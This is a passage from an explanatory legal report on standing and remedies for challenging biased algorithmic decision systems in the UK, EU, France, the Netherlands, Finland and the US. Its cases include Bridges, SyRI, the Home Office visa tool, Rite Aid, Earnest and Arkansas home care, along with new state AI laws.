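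The consumer campaigner Robert Hammond has used the same procedure against Amazon over the algorithm that chooses which seller's offer customers see first. He says the algorithm favours Amazon's own offers and those of sellers who pay for its delivery service, and that shoppers pay more as a result. Tenants might also be able to bring an opt-out claim if landlords used shared pricing software to keep rents high. The training scheme would not qualify, because an employer can discriminate against applicants without restricting competition.

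### Discrimination claims under the Equality Act

The Equality Act 2010 is the most direct route for someone who suspects that a system is biased. To claim for indirect discrimination, the UK's close equivalent of disparate impact, she has to bring the claim herself and show that the practice disadvantages her as well as her group. A union can pay for the claim and represent her, but under the Act it cannot sue in its own name for a group of unnamed workers, which is how the Italian unions sued Deliveroo.

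The Equality Act 2010 deals with statistical harm better than data protection law does. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants challenged a test they had to pass before they could be promoted. Candidates from ethnic minorities passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the gap, only to show that the test disadvantaged their group and that they had failed it. The employer could still show that a particular person had failed for an unrelated reason, such as not preparing.

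If groups A and B differed by race, each of the 700 rejected applicants could use this approach. None would have to prove at the outset that she was one of the 200 who lost a place. That would matter when the tribunal calculated her financial loss, but employment tribunals can award a percentage for a lost chance. In this example, an applicant might receive 28.6% of the value of a place (200 out of 700), and possibly compensation for injury to her feelings.

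A successful claimant may not be able to change the system for anyone else. Tribunals can recommend steps for an employer to take, but since 2015 those steps have had to benefit the claimant, not the wider workforce. The employer may still change the system to avoid further claims.

In *Manjang v Uber Eats*, Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Oxfordshire, claimed indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation after the company removed him from its platform in 2021. The Uber Eats app required him to take photographs of himself so that facial recognition software could confirm his identity, and the company said that his photographs did not match. Manjang argued that such software makes more mistakes with people who are not white. Uber said that its staff reviewed the checks before anyone lost access to work.

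Manjang clearly had standing because he had lost his own work. Proving how the software had treated him was harder because he could not see how it worked or how often it failed for other couriers. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (the public equality body) and a couriers' union helped fund the case. The tribunal refused to strike it out, but Uber settled in March 2024, before the final hearing. Manjang received a payment and got his access back, but no court ruled on whether the checks discriminated against other Black couriers.

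## Who can challenge an AI system used by a government?

If a public body had run the face checks that led to Pa Edrissa Manjang losing his work with Uber Eats, a civil rights group could probably have asked a court to review them without waiting for a courier to sue. In judicial review, a judge can cancel a public body's unlawful decision without working out what anybody lost, whereas a court in a private law case mostly decides whether the defendant owes the claimant something.

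A government can also break the law in a way that affects everyone equally. In *Walton v Scottish Ministers* (2012), a dispute about a new road near Aberdeen, Lord Reed of the UK Supreme Court reasoned that the rule of law would fail if nobody could sue in such a case. The US Supreme Court accepts that sometimes nobody can sue, as it showed when it held that the doctors who objected to an abortion drug lacked standing. Article III requires a personal injury whether the defendant is a government or a company, so someone who challenges a public system in a US federal court must still show one.

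### Campaign groups and "sufficient interest"

English judges often accept that an established campaign group has a sufficient interest to sue over the issues it works on. In 1993 Greenpeace challenged permits for radioactive discharges from the Sellafield nuclear site. The judge let it sue because it had about 2,500 supporters in the area and more expertise than a local resident. A year later, the World Development Movement challenged British aid for a dam in Malaysia, although the aid did not affect its members personally. The court let the group sue because the issue was important, the group had a long record on overseas aid and nobody else was likely to bring a case.

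Not every campaign group has standing. In 2022, the Good Law Project and the Runnymede Trust, a race equality charity, challenged the way ministers had filled senior jobs in the pandemic response. The High Court gave the Runnymede Trust standing to argue that the health secretary had neglected his equality duties, and the charity won on that point. The court held that the Good Law Project had no standing because its stated aims were much broader. A specialist charity is therefore more likely to have standing to challenge a biased algorithm than a group that litigates on many subjects.

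A group must also get the court's permission to proceed and must sue promptly, normally within three months of the decision. The deadline is a problem if a department has used a scoring system for years without announcing it.

### Human rights claims need a victim

Section 7 of the Human Rights Act limits human rights claims to victims. Others cannot avoid this limit by applying for judicial review, because only a victim has a sufficient interest when the review is based on rights under the European Convention on Human Rights.

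The European Court of Human Rights has relaxed the Convention's definition of a victim for secret surveillance. In *Klass v Germany* (1978), five lawyers challenged a law that let the authorities open mail and tap phones without telling the people concerned. They could not show that anyone had monitored them, but the court allowed them to sue because secrecy would otherwise have made the law impossible to challenge. In *Zakharov v Russia* (2015), it held that a person can be a victim if a surveillance law could affect them and their country offers no effective remedy. The Americans who feared army surveillance in *Laird v. Tatum* would have had a better chance under this rule.

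An organisation can be a victim if the state intercepts its own messages, but police facial recognition scans individuals. Groups that campaign against it therefore need an individual claimant.

### *Bridges v South Wales Police*

In December 2017, Ed Bridges passed a police van fitted with facial recognition cameras while shopping in Cardiff. He came within range of the cameras again the following March, at a protest outside an arms fair. The system compared passers-by with a watchlist and almost immediately deleted the data of anyone who did not match. Bridges was not on the watchlist, and the police did not stop him.

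Bridges had standing because the police had scanned his face. The courts held that turning a person's face into biometric data interferes with the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, even if the police keep the data for only a moment. Bridges did not have to show that the scan had any further consequence, and the police force did not dispute his right to sue. The force may have scanned about 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018.

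He lost in the High Court in 2019 but won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020. The police rules left individual officers too much choice about whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force's data protection impact assessment was inadequate because it wrongly assumed that the system did not infringe Article 8.

The force had also breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups. It had never properly checked whether the software made more mistakes with some groups than with others. The manufacturer kept its training data confidential, and without it Bridges's expert could not tell whether the software was biased. That lack of evidence might have defeated a claim for indirect discrimination, but here it counted against the force because the police had the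 duty to find out.

Bridges also argued that the interference was disproportionate, partly because the cameras had scanned so many other people. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument. It considered the effect on him negligible and refused to multiply it by the number of people scanned, which was half a million, although any of them could have brought the case.

The equality duty would help if a city council ran the training scheme and groups A and B differed by race. A race equality charity could ask for a declaration that the council had failed to check the scoring system for bias, without showing who had lost the 200 places. One of the 700 rejected applicants who wanted the court to cancel her own rejection could face an additional obstacle, because English judges must normally refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the claimant would not have been substantially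 different if the public body had acted lawfully. On the simplest assumptions, there is a 71.4% chance that an unbiased system would have rejected her too, which may not be high enough to count as "highly likely".

### Thompson and Carlo against the Metropolitan Police

In February 2024, cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped and questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, sought judicial review of the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition.

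Thompson had a much more obvious injury than Bridges. Carlo complained that the cameras could discourage people from protesting, and Page (2026) notes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that Carlo had avoided protests because of them. The police accepted that both claimants could sue under the Convention, according to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026), so the judges did not have to decide whether staying away from a protest is enough for standing.

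The court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. The claimants had argued that the policy, like the one in *Bridges*, gave officers too much discretion. The court disagreed because the policy allowed the cameras only at crime hotspots, in protective security operations such as those at major events, and where intelligence suggested a wanted person would be present. The policy also set criteria for the watchlists and required senior officers to authorise each use.

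Carlo had standing, but she was not an expert witness. The court excluded or gave no weight to large parts of her statements because it found she had acted as an advocate and offered opinions instead of facts. It also rejected expert reports on how much of London the policy covered and how well the technology worked, because neither question would settle whether the policy was lawful. Evidence about a system's overall reach may therefore be of no use in a judicial review, even if it is important to the public debate.

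Page points out that the claimants framed their case narrowly, which left significant questions unanswered. They did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the police had breached the equality duty, although Bridges had won partly on that second ground. The High Court of Justice noted their concerns about ethnic minority communities but had no separate discrimination claim to decide.

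The claimants had won concessions from the police before the hearing. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight* reports that the police reviewed their policy after the legal action began and replaced it in September 2024. The new policy no longer let officers put people on watchlists merely because they were "victims", "associates" or people at risk of harm. The police also paid Thompson to settle a claim for damages. Thompson is seeking to appeal, and the group is raising money to support him. It says the police scanned 4.2 million faces in London in 2025.

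### The Home Office visa tool

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, could challenge the software that the Home Office used to sort visa applications, even though the charity had never applied for a visa. From 2015, this "streaming tool" rated each applicant green, amber or red. Red applications received more scrutiny and took longer. The ratings were based partly on nationality, and the Home Office kept a secret list of nationalities it considered suspect.

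JCWI sought judicial review with the help of Foxglove, a legal campaign group. JCWI argued that the tool discriminated by race, which under the Equality Act includes nationality. It also described a feedback loop in which officials examined applicants from certain countries more closely and refused more of them, and the tool then treated those refusals as evidence that people from those countries were a greater risk.

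The Equality Act normally requires a person to bring their own discrimination claim, but it expressly allows judicial review. That mattered for visa applicants, who live abroad, may not know how the tool rated them and often have little money for a British lawsuit. JCWI could challenge the sorting rule itself without showing that any particular applicant would otherwise have received a visa.

In August 2020, before the court heard the case, the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool and redesign the process. It promised that the temporary replacement would not use nationality to sort applications, but it did not accept JCWI's allegations. No judge ruled on whether the tool was discriminatory, and the withdrawal did not reopen past refusals.

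### The Dutch welfare system SyRI

Dutch groups were able to rely on Article 8 of the Convention without a victim when they challenged SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), which section 7 would prevent in Britain. SyRI let Dutch authorities combine up to 17 categories of data, including information about work, benefits, tax, housing and debts, to identify people who might be committing fraud. The authorities used it in projects that concentrated on poorer neighbourhoods, and did not automatically tell residents that the system had examined their data or flagged them as a risk.

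Several civil society organisations, including a lawyers' human rights group and two privacy groups, sued the Dutch state in The Hague over SyRI, its fraud-detection system. The trade union federation FNV joined them. Under the Dutch law on collective actions, they could sue without a claimant whom SyRI had wrongly accused. The victim test in the European Convention on Human Rights governs applications to the European Court of Human Rights. Unlike the UK, the Netherlands does not apply it to organisations suing in its own courts.

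On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8. The state had refused to reveal the risk model or the indicators it used, arguing that disclosure could help people avoid detection. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but found the legislation too opaque for anyone to check whether the intrusion was justified. It also saw a risk that the system could make biased connections, for example based on low income or an immigrant background, and did not require the groups to prove that the system had done so.

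The court declared that the legislation authorising SyRI had no binding effect. This removed the system's legal basis nationwide, whereas a person who overturned a single fraud accusation might have changed nothing for anyone else. But the groups won no money for the people SyRI had flagged.

### The French family benefits score

A similar case is pending in France over the score that the national family benefits agency, CNAF, uses to choose whom to check. The groups' application, which Amnesty International (2024) published in English, describes a monthly score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that a person has been overpaid. The score uses data about the recipient and their partner and children. CNAF's payments support 32.3 million people, including 13.5 million children.

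According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), being unemployed, having a low income or receiving disability benefits raises a person's score. This digital rights group and 14 other organisations argue that this is discriminatory and breaches data protection law. Ten more organisations joined them in January 2026, including a union federation and an organisation of single mothers.

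French administrative courts generally hear an association's challenge if the decision affects the interests its statutes commit it to defend, so the organisations did not need to find a parent whose benefits CNAF had wrongly stopped. They first needed a decision to challenge, so they asked CNAF to stop the scoring. When it did not reply, French law treated its silence as a refusal. On 15 October 2024 they asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to cancel that refusal, according to La Quadrature du Net's later brief.

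The organisations do have evidence of statistical harm. In October 2025, France's public ombudsperson, the Défenseur des droits, told the court that the score was discriminatory. The organisations also obtained an internal 2025 CNAF study that, according to La Quadrature du Net, recognised discriminatory effects.

CNAF introduced a new model at the beginning of 2026 and published its source code on 15 January. The organisations' evidence about discrimination covers both this model and the 2018 model. La Quadrature du Net asked CNAF for the older model on 28 January and had received no answer when it filed its last brief (La Quadrature du Net, 2026). The change of model could affect the case, because the Conseil d'État generally judges a refusal to repeal a rule by the circumstances on the day of its ruling.

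The written phase was due to close at the end of January 2026, and the organisations expected a hearing that spring. No ruling had been reported by early December. The organisations want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the CJEU, which could lead to a decision that applies across the EU but would take time. The Conseil d'État's *Protecting copyright from piracy* describes an case about data used to catch online pirates that was referred to the CJEU in July 2021. La Quadrature and three other groups waited until 2026 for the French court's decision in that case.

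### Benefits and jobs in the United States

The three unions that challenged AI monitoring of visa holders had to argue about whether anyone had been injured. Injury is much easier to show when an algorithm has cut someone's benefits.

Arkansas pays for carers to help disabled people on low incomes live at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person needed. In 2016 the state replaced their judgement with an algorithm that sorted people into groups and gave everyone in a group the same number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of help a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

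Legal Aid of Arkansas represented several people whose home-care hours the state had cut after it began using an algorithm to set them. Some had gone without food, stayed in soiled clothes or become more likely to fall. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court accepted that this was irreparable harm and upheld a temporary order against the algorithm's use. Each claimant could compare their hours before and after the change, so they did not have to estimate how many hours another system would have given them. The litigation also exposed mistakes in the software. One of these, in how it handled cerebral palsy, affected hundreds of people.

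The claimants won the state case in 2018 on procedural grounds, because the department had not properly told the public that it planned to switch to the algorithm. The judge struck down the rule that introduced it, which helped everyone in the programme, including people who had not sued. In a related federal case, recipients argued that the state's letters had not properly explained the cuts, violating their constitutional right to due process. Due process requires a state to give people fair notice and a hearing before it takes away benefits to which they have a legal right.

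Due process has also helped people challenge the substance of a formula. In 2016, a federal judge in Idaho ruled for a class of about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities, finding that the tool used to set their care budgets was unconstitutionally unreliable. In Houston, teachers and their union challenged a secret formula that rated teachers by their pupils' test results and could lead to their dismissal. In 2017, a federal judge allowed their due process claim to proceed because they could not check their scores. The school district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

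Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS that led it to wrongly accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. The Michigan Supreme Court decided in 2022 that the people accused could claim damages under the state constitution, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

Challenging a biased public system with statistics alone is much harder. Under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a person who alleges racial discrimination under the US Constitution must prove that the government intended it. Federal rules also bar recipients of federal money from practices with an unjustified disparate impact, but the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue to enforce those rules. A benefits claimant with a clear injury and strong evidence of racial disparity may therefore have standing but no cause of action for the bias.

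### Systems that change before a court rules

The main cases differ in who sued, what harm the claimants had to show and what happened to the system:

| Case | Claimants | Harm required for standing | Result in court | What happened to the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bridges* | One man | A scan of his own face | Declaration that its use was unlawful | Police later resumed under new rules |
| Thompson and Carlo | A man stopped in error and a campaigner | An effect on their own rights, which the police accepted | Claim dismissed | Police rewrote the policy during the case |
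| Visa tool | A charity | None of its own | No ruling | Home Office withdrew it |
| SyRI | Civil society groups | None to a named person | Legislation without binding effect | State did not appeal and stopped using it |
| French benefits score | 25 organisations | None to a named person | Pending | CNAF replaced the model |
| Arkansas home care | People who lost hours | Their own lost care | Rule struck down | State introduced a different assessment in 2019 |

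In three of the six cases, no court had yet ruled when the public body withdrew or changed what the claimants were challenging. The UK government also abandoned its A-level grading algorithm in August 2020, which *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) credits to students. Litigation may not have been the only cause of these changes, but public bodies do take the risk of it into account. In November 2025, CNAF's ethics working group noted a high risk of litigation over such models across Europe and thought a debate about randomly selecting people for checks would be difficult to avoid.

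Withdrawing a system can help people sooner than a judgment would, but it leaves the legal question open for the next system. Courts in England seldom rule on a practice that has ended unless the point matters for other cases. US federal courts are more wary of a government that changes course to avoid a ruling. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his challenge to the no-fly list after the government had removed him from it, because the government had not shown that it would not put him back for the same reasons.

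## When can regulators act, and can anyone make them act?

A regulator needs a legal power and evidence that someone has broken the law, but it does not need an injury of its own. An equality regulator looking into the training scheme could obtain the employer's records, compare the selection rates of groups A and B, and require the employer to correct the score, without having to find the 200 people who lost a place.

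But regulators choose their cases, and what complainants can do if a regulator ignores them depends on where they live.

### Why no victim has to come forward

US federal courts treat a breach of federal law as an injury to the government. A federal agency that sues to enforce a statute therefore satisfies Article III without showing any other harm. European regulators often don't have to sue, because they can issue orders and fines themselves and leave the company to appeal.

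Many statutes also let a regulator act on a risk of harm. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can treat a practice as unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid, unless its benefits outweigh the injury. The Supreme Court held in *TransUnion* that a private plaintiff cannot claim damages in federal court for a risk alone.

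A regulator may avoid the disputes over class actions too. In *General Telephone v. EEOC* (1980), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles discrimination at work, accused a telephone company of discriminating against women. The Supreme Court held that the agency could seek relief for the whole group without meeting the conditions of Rule 23. If the EEOC sued over the training scheme, the judge would not have to decide whether to certify a class that included the 500 people whom an unbiased system would also have rejected. Those 500 people would pose a problem only if the EEOC asked for back pay.

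Regulators can usually demand documents before they bring a case. The three patients who could not show that Cigna had used PxDx on their claims had no such power.

### The FTC's case against Rite Aid

From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting or other trouble. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, including some with pictures from incidents thousands of miles away. Employees who received an alert followed shoppers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and discouraged staff from revealing it, so a shopper accused of theft might never have learned why.

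Rite Aid's system was more likely to produce false matches in stores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in areas where white people were. This difference between stores would not have shown that race caused any particular shopper's false match, but the FTC did not need to show that. It accused Rite Aid of failing to test the system's accuracy, keep out low-quality pictures or train its staff properly.

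Rite Aid settled in December 2023, and the shoppers received no money. The company agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years, and to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them.

### State attorneys general

A state can also sue in federal court on behalf of its residents if it has an interest in their well-being apart from the interests of particular people. In *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982), Puerto Rico accused apple growers in Virginia of discriminating against Puerto Rican workers. Fewer than 1,000 jobs were at stake, but the Supreme Court let Puerto Rico sue because a government has an interest in protecting its residents from discrimination. By that reasoning, the loss of 200 training places might be enough for a state to sue.

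Attorneys general often rely on state consumer protection law instead. In July 2025, Massachusetts settled with Earnest, a student loan company that used AI models to decide who could borrow and on what terms. One model used the average default rate at each applicant's college. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that using this rate was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones, and that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

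Earnest agreed to stop using the college default rate, adopt written policies on AI and report regularly to the attorney general. No borrower had to show that she would have received a better offer from a different model, but the $2.5 million went to the state.

### Less federal enforcement of disparate impact

*Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, a note by the law firm Frost Brown Todd, describes the Earnest case as an example of state action after federal agencies had scaled back enforcement. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. The EEOC then told its staff to close, by the end of September, complaints based only on disparate impact.

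In December 2025, the Justice Department also repealed the disparate impact part of its rules for organisations that receive federal money. Only the government could have enforced that part, because *Alexander v. Sandoval* had barred private individuals from suing to enforce it.

The order could not repeal statutes, so private plaintiffs such as Derek Mobley can still bring disparate impact claims where Congress has provided for them. The EEOC can also still pursue intentional discrimination carried out through software. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle an EEOC case over software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, affecting more than 200 applicants. The training scheme's score contains no such rule. The evidence against it is the difference in results, and federal agencies have now largely stopped pursuing cases of that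 kind.

### Colorado and Texas

Some new AI laws let only a state attorney general enforce them. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a duty on an institution and a right that an affected person can invoke. Its example is a North Carolina framework that directs state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect but declares that it creates no enforceable right. A law that only an attorney general can enforce likewise imposes a duty without giving affected people a right to invoke, but someone outside the organisation can enforce that duty.

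Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new version, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 in fields such as employment, education, housing and credit. A company must tell people if it uses an automated system that materially influences such a decision. If the outcome is bad for someone, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in it. The person can then ask for more information, correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision.

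Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and normally has to give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. The National Law Review puts the maximum fine at $20,000 per violation. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the work in the first year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* objects that individuals cannot sue a company for violating their rights under the Act. The Act could still help them sue under other statutes, which it leaves in place. A rejected applicant can find out that an automated system influenced the decision, along with the system's name and developer. The Act also confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable under the state's existing discrimination law, according to their share of the fault. That might have helped Carmen Arroyo, who lost her federal case because the landlord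 had chosen CrimSAFE's settings. She would still have had to show that CrimSAFE's developer was partly at fault.

Enforcement of Colorado's law might not begin in January. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* invited comments on draft rules until 26 October 2026. Business groups asked for changes and complained about the short time left to comply, as reported in Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Elon Musk's company xAI has also challenged the law in court, and according to LawFuel, a court order suspends enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI does not have to file that request until the rules are final.

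Texas's AI law, *H.B. No. 149*, has applied since January 2026. It forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. Disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to prove that intent, so the gap between groups A and B would not be enough on its own. Fisher Phillips' *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be Texas* points out that state law already banned intentional discrimination.

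The Texas attorney general must provide an online complaint form and, after receiving a complaint, can demand information such as how a company measures its system's performance. This could reveal a bias that the company knew about and kept. But the Act provides the form for "consumers", a term that excludes people acting in an employment context, so a rejected job applicant may not qualify. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. The penalty for each violation is $10,000 to $12,000 if the company could have corrected it and $80,000 to $200,000 if it could not.

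### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. The White House asked Congress for a national standard in March 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that none of this has become a statute and that, in EPIC's view, neither the president nor the FTC can override state law alone.

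In July, the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a state AI law where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The FTC gave Colorado's law as an example, saying it appears to force companies to change their models' output for ideological reasons. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the proposal was aimed at the revised version of Colorado's law. The FTC's argument looks weak against that version, which mainly requires notices, records and an opportunity for human review, and does not specify what companies' models should produce.

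The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers about risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would leave in place generally applicable laws and rules for deployers. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, now also wants to preserve stricter state rules. A case like the one against Earnest, which relied on general consumer protection and lending law, could probably go ahead under either version.

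### The Finnish credit score

In July 2015, the lender Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in his thirties who was trying to buy building materials online. He spoke Finnish and lived in a thinly populated rural area. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that he asked the company to justify its decision.

Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the matter to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. According to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the tribunal found discrimination based on the man's language, sex, age and place of residence. The company had relied on statistics about people like him without assessing his own ability to pay.

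On 21 March 2018, the tribunal prohibited the company from repeating the practice and set a €100,000 fine, due only if it disobeyed. This case did have an identifiable victim, but the Ombudsman brought it and asked for a ban that would protect other applicants. The EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* describes a separate order from a second regulator, which required Svea Ekonomi to change how it processed data and to explain the logic of its automated decisions to a person who had complained.

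At the time of the ruling, the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman said that other lenders seemed to use similar scores, and planned to examine them. Eight years later, *Supervision release 8 April 2026* (FIN-FSA, 2026), a review of lenders by the Finnish financial supervisor, found that some had still not checked whether their scoring criteria complied with equality law.

### Regulators under the GDPR and the AI Act

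Data protection authorities in the EU can investigate on their own initiative, inspect a company's systems, ban unlawful processing and impose fines. In November 2024, Italy's authority fined Foodinho, part of the delivery company Glovo, €5 million over its handling of more than 35,000 riders' data. The authority had opened the investigation itself after the company's system sent an account deactivation message to a rider who had died in a road accident.

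The AI Act adds market surveillance authorities, which can demand a high-risk system's documents and training data and require the provider to correct or withdraw the system. Member states had to appoint these authorities by 2 August 2025, but many missed that date. Anyone can complain to them under Article 85, and the authorities can also act without a complaint.

A third group of public bodies, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, protects fundamental rights. Article 77 gives them access to the documents the Act requires companies to keep about Annex III systems, when they need those documents for their work. If the documents do not show whether a company has breached fundamental rights, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to arrange technical tests. For the training scheme, that could mean rerunning the stored applications through a corrected model.

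The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have sent requests for documents through the market surveillance authority. This would have spared companies from answering several regulators, but an equality body would have had to wait for another authority to act.

Member states had to publish a list of their fundamental rights bodies by 2 November 2024. Ireland named nine, while several other countries were late. Their power under the AI Act is not yet fully working in any member state, because the duty to keep documents about Annex III systems does not begin until December 2027. Until then, an equality body has to rely on its powers under national law, which vary between countries even after the 2024 directives.

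### Regulators in the UK

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, can order an organisation to stop using personal data unlawfully, whether or not anyone has suffered a loss. In February 2024, it ordered Serco Leisure and several related trusts to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 employees at 38 leisure centres. The ICO found that Serco Leisure had not shown why it needed biometric data when it could have used identity cards, for example.

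The ICO has also audited companies that supply AI recruitment tools, with their agreement. It reported in November 2024 that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics and that others guessed a candidate's gender or ethnicity from their name, and it made almost 300 recommendations. A rejected candidate would have had little chance of discovering these practices, but companies can refuse a voluntary audit.

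The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which helped fund Pa Edrissa Manjang's claim against Uber Eats, can also act in its own name. It can investigate an organisation it suspects of discrimination, require it to plan changes, and ask a court for an injunction. Under the Equality Act 2006, the Commission can act even if it knows of no one affected by the discrimination. It could therefore challenge the training scheme if groups A and B differed by race, even though a union could not do so in its own name.

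In judicial review, the Commission can also argue that a public body has breached human rights. The Commission need not be a victim itself, as long as the act has or would have a victim. Big Brother Watch needed an individual claimant to make the same argument.

Since the end of 2025, some organisations have been able to make super-complaints to Ofcom, the communications regulator, under the Online Safety Act 2023. A super-complaint is about a problem that affects many people, such as a recommendation system that promotes self-harm videos to teenagers. The organisation must represent users or the public, have relevant expertise and be independent of the companies that Ofcom regulates. It does not have to identify a victim or have a mandate from one.

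A super-complaint must normally concern more than one service. Ofcom can accept one about a single company if the complaint is particularly important or affects a particularly large number of people. Ofcom must publish a response but does not have to take enforcement action. The Online Safety Act covers search engines and services where users share content, so a charity could not use this procedure against a hiring tool or a credit score.

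### When a regulator does nothing

Suppose one of the 700 rejected applicants complains to a regulator about her score. It may not respond, or it may close the case in the employer's favour. Her options depend on the regulator:

| Regulator | If it does not respond | If it rejects the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection authority | A court can make it deal with the complaint | A court can examine the facts and the law in full |
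| UK ICO | A tribunal can order it to respond | Judicial review of whether it acted lawfully |
| US federal agency | Usually nothing, unless a statute requires a specific step | Usually nothing |

Under Article 78 of the GDPR, a person who complains to a data protection authority can take it to court if it doesn't inform her of the complaint's progress or outcome within three months. In December 2023, the CJEU decided two joined cases about Schufa, C-26/22 and C-64/22, which concerned how closely a court must examine an authority's decision to reject a complaint.

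Two people in Germany had been released from their remaining debts after insolvency. The public register deleted this information after six months, but Schufa kept it for three years, which made it harder for them to get credit. They complained to the data protection authority in Hesse, which found nothing unlawful. When they went to court, the authority argued that a complaint was like a petition, so a judge could check only whether the authority had looked into the matter and replied.

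The CJEU disagreed and held that the authority's decision was subject to full judicial review. A complainant can therefore ask a judge to decide that the authority was wrong about the law or the facts, without having to show that it acted unreasonably. The court also held that Schufa could not keep the information longer than the public register did.

The authority still has some choice in how it responds to a breach. In another case from Hesse, a savings bank employee looked at a customer's data without permission. The bank disciplined the employee, and the authority took no further action. The CJEU held in September 2024 that an authority does not have to impose a fine or use another corrective power if that is not necessary to deal with the breach.

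Article 78 helps less with statistical harm. The applicant can have a judge review how the authority dealt with her own data, but she has no clear right to make the authority examine the other 1,999 applications. Court cases also take time. From April 2027, a new EU regulation will set deadlines for authorities to complete cross-border investigations, normally 12 to 15 months.

In the UK, section 166 of the Data Protection Act 2018 lets a complainant ask a tribunal to order the ICO to take appropriate steps to respond, or to report on progress. The Open Rights Group supported a complaint about online advertising that led to *Killock and Veale v Information Commissioner* (2021), in which the Upper Tribunal held that section 166 deals with procedural failures. A complainant cannot use it to make a tribunal reconsider the outcome of the complaint.

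To challenge the outcome, she has to seek judicial review in the High Court, which costs much more. Ben Delo tried this after the ICO decided that a payments company had probably been entitled to withhold some of his data. In 2023 the Court of Appeal held that the ICO must consider every complaint and inform the complainant of the outcome, but does not have to reach a firm conclusion on whether the company broke the law. The court noted that Delo could sue the company himself, but suing is little help to someone whose claim is worth £100 or who needs the ICO's powers to find out what happened.

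US law is the least favourable to complainants. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection in two states asked the Food and Drug Administration to intervene because it had not approved the drugs for executions. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The Court reasoned that an agency has to weigh its resources and its chances of success, and that it does not use its power against anyone when it declines to act.

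A complainant can overcome the presumption if the statute tells the agency when it must act. The Court also left open whether judges can review a general policy so extreme that it amounts to abandoning the agency's legal responsibilities. A complainant might argue that the EEOC's refusal to pursue disparate impact complaints is such a policy. The EEOC could reply that it still enforces the rest of the statute and that workers can sue their employers themselves.

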